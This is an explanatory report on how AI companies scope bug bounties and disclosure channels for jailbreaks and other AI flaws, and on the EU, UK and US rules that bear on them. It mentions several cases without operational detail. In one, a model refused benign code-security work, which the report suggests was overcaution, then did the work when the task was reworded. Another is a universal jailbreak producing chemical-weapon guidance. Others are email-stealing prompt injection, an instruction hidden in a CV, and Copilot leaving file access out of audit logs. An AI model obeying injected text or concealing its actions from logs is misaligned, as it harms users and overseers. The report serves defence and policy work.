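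The companies also choose which harms to pay for, and their choices change. Anthropic paid for cyber jailbreaks in 2024, left them out in 2025 and opened an unpaid channel for them in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this channel is so much more open than the one for biology, since the channel opened right after the government's intervention. Biological information is more dangerous to publish, which may be part of the reason, but that can't explain why only the biology reports earn money. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could have earned $25,000 in May 2025 but would probably earn nothing under the current rules.

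## What happens to reports that are out of scope

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that no bounty covers can still report it, but usually through a channel with no payment and no guarantee of a reply. Some researchers publish the jailbreak instead.

### Feedback buttons and safety mailboxes

Eight companies, including OpenAI, GitHub, Dropbox, Cohere and Canva, direct AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. Piao and colleagues found that the channel may be a web form, a button in the product or an email address. Some policies tell people to contact the company's AI developers without explaining how.

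Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting channels. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Users can also submit a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, though Google warns that it may take no action. Both channels are reasonable for reporting a single bad answer, but neither has a place to describe the technique behind a universal jailbreak, which Google would need to know.

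SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to a safety mailbox. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak with redacted screenshots, some of which showed step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A report this serious deserved an answer, but one case doesn't show how the company treats other reports.

Researchers with contacts inside a company have a better chance of getting a finding noticed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to approach people they knew. Even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problem.

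Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear lawsuits. They quote a warning by legal scholars that a record of a risk might "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They have no direct evidence that this fear motivated any particular company, and an understaffed safety team would be just as silent.

A researcher who gets no answer can publish, as John Russell did with his Copilot findings and Tenable did with the filename attack. Publishing warns users and may embarrass the company into a fix, but it is a bad option for a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says that neither a private email nor a social media post ensures a fix.

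### Lost credit and missing warnings

Companies often thank people publicly for accepted security reports, but a report sent through a feedback button leaves no public record. A newcomer who specialises in jailbreaks therefore has few ways to build a track record. This matters more now that the programmes that pay the most select people by their record. Anthropic prefers experienced applicants for its biology programme, and GitHub (2026) reserves its private scheme for researchers who "consistently deliver high-quality, high-impact work".

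Other companies may also miss a warning. The hardware shop's assistant runs on a rented model, so the prompt that made it explain how to make a poisonous gas may also work on a rival shop's assistant. If the researcher tells only the first shop, the model's supplier and the rival may never find out. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward such reports to the supplier or name the models they use and direct researchers to the supplier's policy.

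The model's supplier may not pass the warning on either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors. The table shows its findings for OpenAI's two forms and CERT/CC's.

| | OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's content form | CERT/CC's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 4 | 6–9 | 13 |
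| Total fields | 7 | 12–15 | 23–29 |
| Lets people report anonymously | No | No | Yes |
| Shares or coordinates reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has a route to public disclosure | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who reports a bad answer to OpenAI has to fill in more fields than someone who reports a security flaw, and people outside the company are less likely to hear about the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers can warn each other through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

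### Which AI flaws get a CVE

In an early thought experiment, CERT/CC staff considered what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*).

The CVE Program has since set up an AI working group, which drafted guidance on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files. According to CVE Board minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

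NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to the database in an SQL injection. The database runs the attacker's command as designed, and the website is at fault for letting it through. NVIDIA thinks that a model that responds to a hostile prompt is also working normally, so any CVE should be assigned to the application that failed to control access to the model or detect the prompt.

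Before giving a model a CVE, Nvidia would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the flaw is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Its answer to both is almost always no. The one exception it allows is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because users can then identify and replace the specific damaged file.

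This argument works well for agents. Windsurf's developers, for example, could respond to its CVE by adding the missing approval step. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks. The shop can filter questions about gas, but the model's tendency to answer them comes from its supplier and may affect every application built on the model. Under Nvidia's approach, each of those applications would need its own CVE, and probably none would get one. Nvidia also publishes models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

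Companies sometimes fix an AI flaw without issuing a CVE. In 2025 Zack Korman, a security executive, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording the access in the customer's audit log if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed this in August but issued no CVE, because customers didn't have to do anything to receive the fix. That rule is sensible if a CVE is only a reminder to install an update, but a customer who had used the log to investigate a leak would have wanted to know that it might be incomplete.

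AI companies may get more say in these rules. In April 2026, the CISA official in charge of its CVE Program work said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The companies know their models best, but they would also be helping to decide what counts as a vulnerability in their own products.

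### Legal protection for researchers

People who test a chatbot's safeguards usually have to ask for things that the company's usage policy forbids, so they need a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws (roughly 32 companies) and in 18% of those that don't (roughly 22). Together, these companies make up about a fifth of the 264 in the study.

The companies in that 67% may not all protect research on model behaviour, because a safe harbour covers only people who follow the programme's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if the rules exclude jailbreaks, researchers can't be sure the safe harbour applies to them. OpenAI has removed some of this doubt by promising that its safe harbour also covers research on its models, although its ordinary security bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman,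 Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt alongside an existing one for ordinary security research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it also covers AI safety research and work on unintended behaviour that can affect security. It therefore suits researchers whose findings a company might not class as vulnerabilities. However, it protects researchers only if a company adopts it, and a company can make promises only about its own actions, so someone testing the shop's assistant might also need permission from the model's supplier.

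A company can also punish a researcher by closing their account. This is harder to prevent than legal action, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request, and an automated system that bans one will probably ban the other. Companies could let researchers register in advance, but then they would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

US copyright law has not solved this problem. It generally forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024, the office declined to recommend it, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than the ban on bypassing locks. The decision didn't make the research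 illegal, but it left researchers dependent on each company's promises.

A researcher who shows that a model can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping or sending the output. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems offered any guidance on this.

### A shared system for reporting AI flaws

In 2025, Longpre and researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions proposed a way to recover much of what reporters and other companies lose when a report is out of scope. According to Stanford HAI, the proposal has three parts: a standard report, protection from lawsuits and account bans for people who test in good faith, and a coordination centre that would tell the industry about flaws and track how developers respond.

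FLARE-AI is a working version of the standard report with a system for sending it to several recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't let them submit the material. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

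Both people and software can read the resulting report. The reporter can download it or choose which companies, government agencies and databases receive it. Longpre and colleagues had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and developers said they need to know the model's version and how the person reached it, for example through its website or through another product such as Cursor. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for everything else. Better details would also help staff reproduce a result.

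Some out-of-scope reports go to CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports about ordinary software since 1988. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at its parent institute, says its staff have learned from AI reports that people often tell a single vendor about a flaw and don't check whether other products have the same weakness (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). CERT/CC can examine a report across products, contact every affected company and issue CVEs. However, Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about CERT/CC or similar organisations.

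Others want an independent body to settle disputes as well as pass on reports. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed that an independent panel should decide disagreements about AI flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks on a common scale, alert all affected developers at once and pay finders from a fund the developers contribute to. A researcher could then get a second opinion and a reward without depending on the company whose model failed.

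These systems have had little testing. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws and pointed out confusing terms. The team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, by one of the people behind the 2024 proposal, admits that their paper on the proposal doesn't discuss its drawbacks, "mostly because it’s untested".

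A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse that tests and grades jailbreaks would have to store them. Small developers may struggle to connect their systems to a shared system. Companies can still ignore a report submitted through a form, or disagree that an offensive answer is a flaw.

The greatest practical difficulty may be the extra work that easy reporting creates. If one person can send a report to ten companies in a minute, ten teams have to read it. That is useful when all ten companies have the flaw, but very wasteful when the report is wrong.

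### The flood of AI-written reports

Many bounty programmes could no longer keep up with their reports in 2026. In August, Apple confirmed that it had limited how many security reports each person can submit. According to *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026), Apple explained that AI tools find real flaws faster but also produce many false or poorly supported reports, and that people still have to check every report. A French news report, *Apple a plafonné le nombre de rapports de bogues*, adds that Apple introduced a 30-day suspension period for submissions.

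The limit also delayed reports of real flaws. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) reports that researchers at Bynario, a security company, said it had held up their reports of dozens of vulnerabilities, including an attack on macOS that TechSpot values at $200,000. A cap on each person's reports applies equally to someone with 50 good findings and someone with 50 invented ones. GitHub's private scheme avoids this by giving proven researchers faster responses and higher pay, but it does less to help an unknown person with one excellent report.

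Google now prefers short reports containing proof that staff can run to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The company lowered some Chrome rewards and raised some for Android. It denied that it was cutting costs, and expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it had paid in 2025. That October, its open-source bounty programme nevertheless stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities.

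OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Good reports earn a multiplier, and a five-level loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to people at higher levels. OpenAI seems to want better reports rather than fewer, although higher rewards may tempt more people to send bad ones.

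Valid reports can also overwhelm maintainers. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused its payouts because AI was helping people find flaws faster than volunteers and other maintainers could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that, as a result, Node.js, software for running web applications, stopped paying rewards but still accepts reports. Better proof would save reviewers' time but wouldn't help the people who write the fixes. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described pressure at every stage, including assigning CVEs.

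### Whether cost explains the exclusions

A report written with AI is different from a report about a flaw in AI. Someone can use a chatbot to write up the faulty search box on the shop's website, or find a jailbreak and describe it without AI. Apple's limit applies to both kinds of report, and the programmes that stopped paying for reports or accepting them mostly covered ordinary software. A company can ask whether a report was written with AI. Piao and colleagues found two companies with rules on researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose it.

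No company appears to have said publicly that it excluded AI flaws because of the flood. The flood is also unlikely to be the original reason, since Google excluded jailbreaks in 2023 and OpenAI put model behaviour out of scope by 2024, well before the restrictions of 2026. The flood could still make companies less willing to reverse those decisions.

Scope rules save staff a lot of work. If a programme receives 1,000 reports a month, 50 of them valid, and staff spend an hour on each report, they spend 20 hours for every valid one. If AI tools add another 1,000 reports, only ten of them valid, that rises to about 33 hours. If 200 of the 2,000 reports concern a chatbot's answers, and a scope rule lets staff close each of those in three minutes, staff save 190 hours a month. They save the same amount of time whether those 200 reports are worthless or include a serious jailbreak, because nobody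 tests them.

AI flaws may also take longer than average to check, since they can require many repeated tests or a specialist's opinion. However, in the first year of Google's AI bounty, these reports led to changes about as often as other reports to Google did, which doesn't suggest that they were unusually wasteful. Google didn't publish how long staff spent on them, and that year came before the flood of reports, so checking them may be less worthwhile now.

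A company that mainly wants to save its reviewers' time could say so in its rules. It could limit the number of jailbreak reports it accepts from each person, or require that a jailbreak work on several different questions before staff review it. Researchers would then know that the limit was due to staffing, and the company could relax it once automated testing made reports easier to check. If the company instead describes the same flaws as expected or harmless, researchers can't tell whether it would accept the reports if it had more reviewers.

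## What laws and public bodies require

Companies can largely choose what their bug bounty programmes exclude, because no law discussed here obliges them to pay for a report. A company that pays nothing may still have a legal duty to receive reports, deal with the flaws or warn the authorities. The European Union has gone furthest in imposing such duties. The UK and the US mostly offer advice, but in June 2026 a US order over one reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks.

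### The duties in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will then need a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a single point of contact where users can report flaws. That contact can't consist only of automated tools such as chatbots. Makers will also have to handle vulnerabilities effectively for as long as they support the product, usually at least five years.

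The act mentions bug bounties only as something makers may use to encourage reports, so a company could comply without paying for them. The scope of any bounty it offered would determine which reports earn money, but not which vulnerabilities the company has to handle.

Makers that find a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever makes or maintains it, deal with the flaw in their own product and share any fix they have written. In a dispute like the one over MCP, a company selling an affected product in the EU couldn't just wait for Anthropic to change its code. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, explains that makers are responsible for the finished product, but not for whether each open-source component they build into it complies.

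One duty has already begun. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that this includes products already on the market. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable for an exploited vulnerability:

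- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notice within 72 hours, with general information and a first assessment
- a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available

Makers send all of these notices to a national incident response team and to ENISA through one website, which went live in September, as Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The act counts the 14 days for the final report from a "corrective or mitigating measure", so a partial defence is enough to start the count. If nobody finds such a measure, the final report never falls due, but the first two notices still do. Micro and small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

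Makers must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw, even if users have nothing to install, as with the gap in Copilot's audit log.

The reporting duty depends on "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the vulnerability. A researcher who moves data between two test accounts doesn't trigger it, however serious the finding.

### Apps, websites and rented models

The act covers products that a company supplies to users, such as a program they install. Orrick explains that it usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely, and many people use chatbots that way, through a web browser.

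The act makes an exception for remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the product's maker designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. The act gives the example of a mobile app that relies on a database its maker provides as a service. A chatbot company's phone app seems to fit, because it can do very little without the model on the company's servers. The model would then count as part of the product. If the company offered the same model only through a website, the act would probably not apply.

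The hardware shop's assistant is on a website, so the act probably doesn't cover it. If the shop moved the assistant into an app, the act would cover the app but perhaps not the model. The act excludes cloud services developed outside the product maker's responsibility, and the shop rents the model from an AI company that developed it independently. The shop would then be responsible for its instructions, its filters and the assistant's access to customer data, but not clearly for the model that produced the recipe.

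NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, sets security duties for medium-sized and large cloud providers, including those whose services fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. It regulates how organisations manage their security rather than the design of each product. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act isn't binding, although Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the act to follow it. The guidance leaves out the overlap with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission may address later.

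### Applying the definition to three AI flaws

The European Union defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Like the ISO definition, this does not require a mistake in the code. The term "cyber threat" comes from a 2019 EU regulation and covers anything that could harm computer systems, their users or other people.

An indirect prompt injection that steals email easily fits this definition, because a stranger can exploit a weakness in the assistant to take private data. If the assistant is part of a covered product and a criminal has used the attack on a real victim, the maker has 24 hours to send the first warning.

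A jailbreak is harder to classify. It certainly exploits a weakness or susceptibility in the model, and "other people" could include a stranger poisoned with the shop assistant's recipe. However, the act measures risk by the loss or disruption that an incident could cause, and under EU law an incident has to compromise data or services, which the recipe does not do. An analyst using CVSS would reach the same result for the same reason. The narrower reading, which excludes jailbreaks, seems more likely because the rest of the act is about protecting data and functions, but the wording allows the wider one.

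The reporting duty also depends on who owns the system, because it applies only if an attacker exploits the flaw "without permission of the system owner". Jailbreaking a chatbot on a company's servers may meet this condition, since the company's usage policy forbids it. Jailbreaking a downloaded model on one's own laptop does not, because the person doing it owns the system.

Most hallucinations are not vulnerabilities under this definition because no attacker is involved. An exception is when a coding assistant repeatedly recommends the same non-existent software package, because an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for developers to install it. A company that excludes all hallucinations would therefore exclude a few flaws that the act probably covers.

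### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, applies to AI systems whether people install them or use them online. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities and change how the systems behave. The article names several attacks that developers should guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

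The candidate in the NCSC's example, who hid an instruction in a CV, was attacking this kind of system. Under Article 15, the developer of a recruitment tool could not dismiss such an attack as normal model behaviour. The hardware shop's assistant is not high-risk, so the article does not protect the shop's customers in this way. The article also does not require anyone to run a public disclosure programme.

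Some products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its maker demonstrates this in the product's declaration of conformity. The system must still meet the separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a recruitment tool that invents a criminal record for an applicant might break the law even if it is secure.

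These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, amended the AI Act. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the amendment postpones the high-risk rules so that technical standards and other support can be ready first. The Commission originally proposed December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

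### The AI Act's rules for the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models that could create risks on a very large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model against attacks, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

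Harm outside the product counts here. If a universal jailbreak gave real help with a biological weapon, the developer couldn't dismiss it because its own data and systems were unaffected. A jailbreak that only made the model insult the person using it would fall far below the threshold.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The code lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as ways to learn about a model's risks after release, but developers can choose other methods. Anthropic's and OpenAI's private campaigns on biological jailbreaks are close to what it recommends. A health chatbot that tells one patient to take a dangerous dose would normally fall outside all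 four risks, and it also falls outside those campaigns.

### British advice on safeguard bypasses

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, published *From bugs to bypasses* in September 2025 after working on it with the National Cyber Security Centre. The proposal explores how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can help with AI safeguards. A safeguard bypass is roughly what most companies call a jailbreak. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the proposal covers both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. The proposal draws on the institute's experience judging Gray Swan's competition to attack AI agents.

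Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the conditions for a useful programme. Participants need a clear scope so that they know what counts as success. The company should review its own safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before it invites outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations. Rowe adds that developers first need mature security management, or they might not handle the reports properly.

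Anthropic's biology programme meets the condition on scope unusually well because it gives participants the exact questions. Google's thumbs-down button doesn't let people track a report. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, on which the proposal builds, recommends a web form that is easy to find, accepts anonymous reports and automatically gives each one a reference number. A company could offer such a form for jailbreaks at little cost, even without money for rewards.

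The British proposal doesn't require companies to accept jailbreak reports. It warns that sorting and managing them could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. It leaves several questions for further research, including how to reward participants, mitigate the weaknesses they find and rate severity without knowing where a model will be used. Anthropic's later severity scale doesn't answer the last question either. Kevin Curran supported taking bypasses seriously but told Rowe that "disclosure on its own is not enough", because defences have to keep up with the attacks.

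The UK also has a voluntary code for AI security, published on 31 January 2025, which asks developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. In *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Booth and Woolslayer expect it to influence international standards. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, Woolslayer observes that the newest standards emphasise continuous disclosure because developers keep changing models and safeguards after launch. Both writers work for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes, but the argument for continuous disclosure is still good because further training can bring back a flaw that had disappeared.

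### Guidance from CISA and NIST

Most US guidance, including CISA's, is only advisory for private companies. In 2023 CISA argued that AI is a kind of software and that the usual principles of secure design apply to it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US government and industry, gives more specific advice in its 2024 guide to developing generative AI securely. It recommends that organisations include vulnerabilities in AI models in their disclosure policies. A company that follows this advice would not exclude everything a model does from its security process. In its 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST covers jailbreaks and both direct and indirect prompt injection, and says that the known defences have limits. Neither document requires a company to accept a particular report.

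An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies can share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse could help with warnings that never reach other companies, but only if it handles flaws in AI models as well as the ordinary software flaws that AI models find.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

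Ten days after that executive order, the US government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the technique his company's researchers had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, invoking national security authorities. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

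The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive or use a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* explains that Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Under US export rules, sharing a controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

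The best-known account of the finding comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs the company Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report privately, and she said no other outside expert had read it. According to her account in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026), the researchers gave Anthropic's models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it did so, and after further prompts it wrote scripts to test the patches.

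Moussouris argued that this was not a jailbreak, because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She and more than 100 other security leaders also signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

Her account is persuasive about the harm but less so about the word "jailbreak". The model refused a task, then did much the same task when the researchers reworded it, which is how many jailbreaks work. But the refusal may have been the mistake, because Anthropic classes fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities as benign. Anthropic's safety margin may explain the refusal. Moussouris described the scripts as tests for patches, while Anthropic reported that in one case the model's code demonstrated how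 to exploit a vulnerability. Both can be true, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

Anthropic made similar points to officials before the order took effect. Axios reports that the company called the technique relatively simple, said other models could do the same, and denied that the technique showed a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Companies give similar reasons when they reject a report, but Anthropic's arguments didn't prevent the shutdown.

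The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new filter against the reported technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reviewed the safeguards first. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the reported technique justified a shutdown.

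Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. It also set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Fortune (2026) links these promises to the company wanting to avoid further delays to its releases. The promises are voluntary, but they give Anthropic a reason to examine jailbreak reports that an ordinary bounty would close as out of scope.

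### How the rules treat the four reasons

The table compares the reasons for excluding AI flaws with the two EU laws and the British and American guidance. The table covers a company's duty to deal with a flaw, not any duty to pay for a report.

| Reason | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | UK and US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is expected | Rejects it as a complete answer | Rejects it for the attacks in Article 15 | Leaves it open |
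| No harm has been shown | Accepts it if nobody could exploit the flaw; leaves most jailbreaks open | Rejects it for large-scale risks outside the product | Leaves it open |
| Staff cannot reproduce the result | Rejects it if there is reliable evidence of a real attack; otherwise leaves it open | Leaves it open | Partly accepts it |
| Nobody can fix the flaw | Rejects it | Rejects it where developers can reduce the risk | Mostly rejects it |

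The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess the risks of uses they can reasonably foresee, as well as those they intended. A company that calls a dangerous behaviour "expected" because everyone knows it happens is admitting that it foresaw the risk. The claim that a behaviour is expected still holds for a feature such as OpenAI's sandbox. In the MCP dispute, it would help a maker only if the product's other protections kept strangers from reaching the command setting.

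Orrick explains that, under the Commission's guidance, makers must also judge risks against the level of security the law requires, not their own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A company therefore can't settle whether a flaw is harmful by announcing that it accepts the risk. If the flaw were in a covered product, GitHub would need evidence to support calling it "a security/usability tradeoff". The act does allow makers to consider how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do, so they can still give a trivial flaw a low priority.

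The act's definition of an exploitable vulnerability sets no minimum success rate. It requires only that an attacker could use the vulnerability effectively "under practical operational conditions", so an injection that works on 5% of victims could qualify, although OpenAI's bounty would reject it. Once there is reliable evidence of one real theft, the maker has to report the vulnerability even if staff never manage to reproduce it. Under the British proposal, reports should be easy to reproduce, which is more favourable to companies, but the company is expected to provide some of the tools.

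The claim that nobody can fix a flaw gets the least support. Orrick notes that the Commission accepts that makers can't eliminate every risk. But if the available measures leave too much risk, a maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, an email assistant could lose its ability to send messages without approval. The US government also accepted an imperfect fix for Fable 5, lifting the controls after Anthropic added a filter that still lets through a small fraction of attempts.
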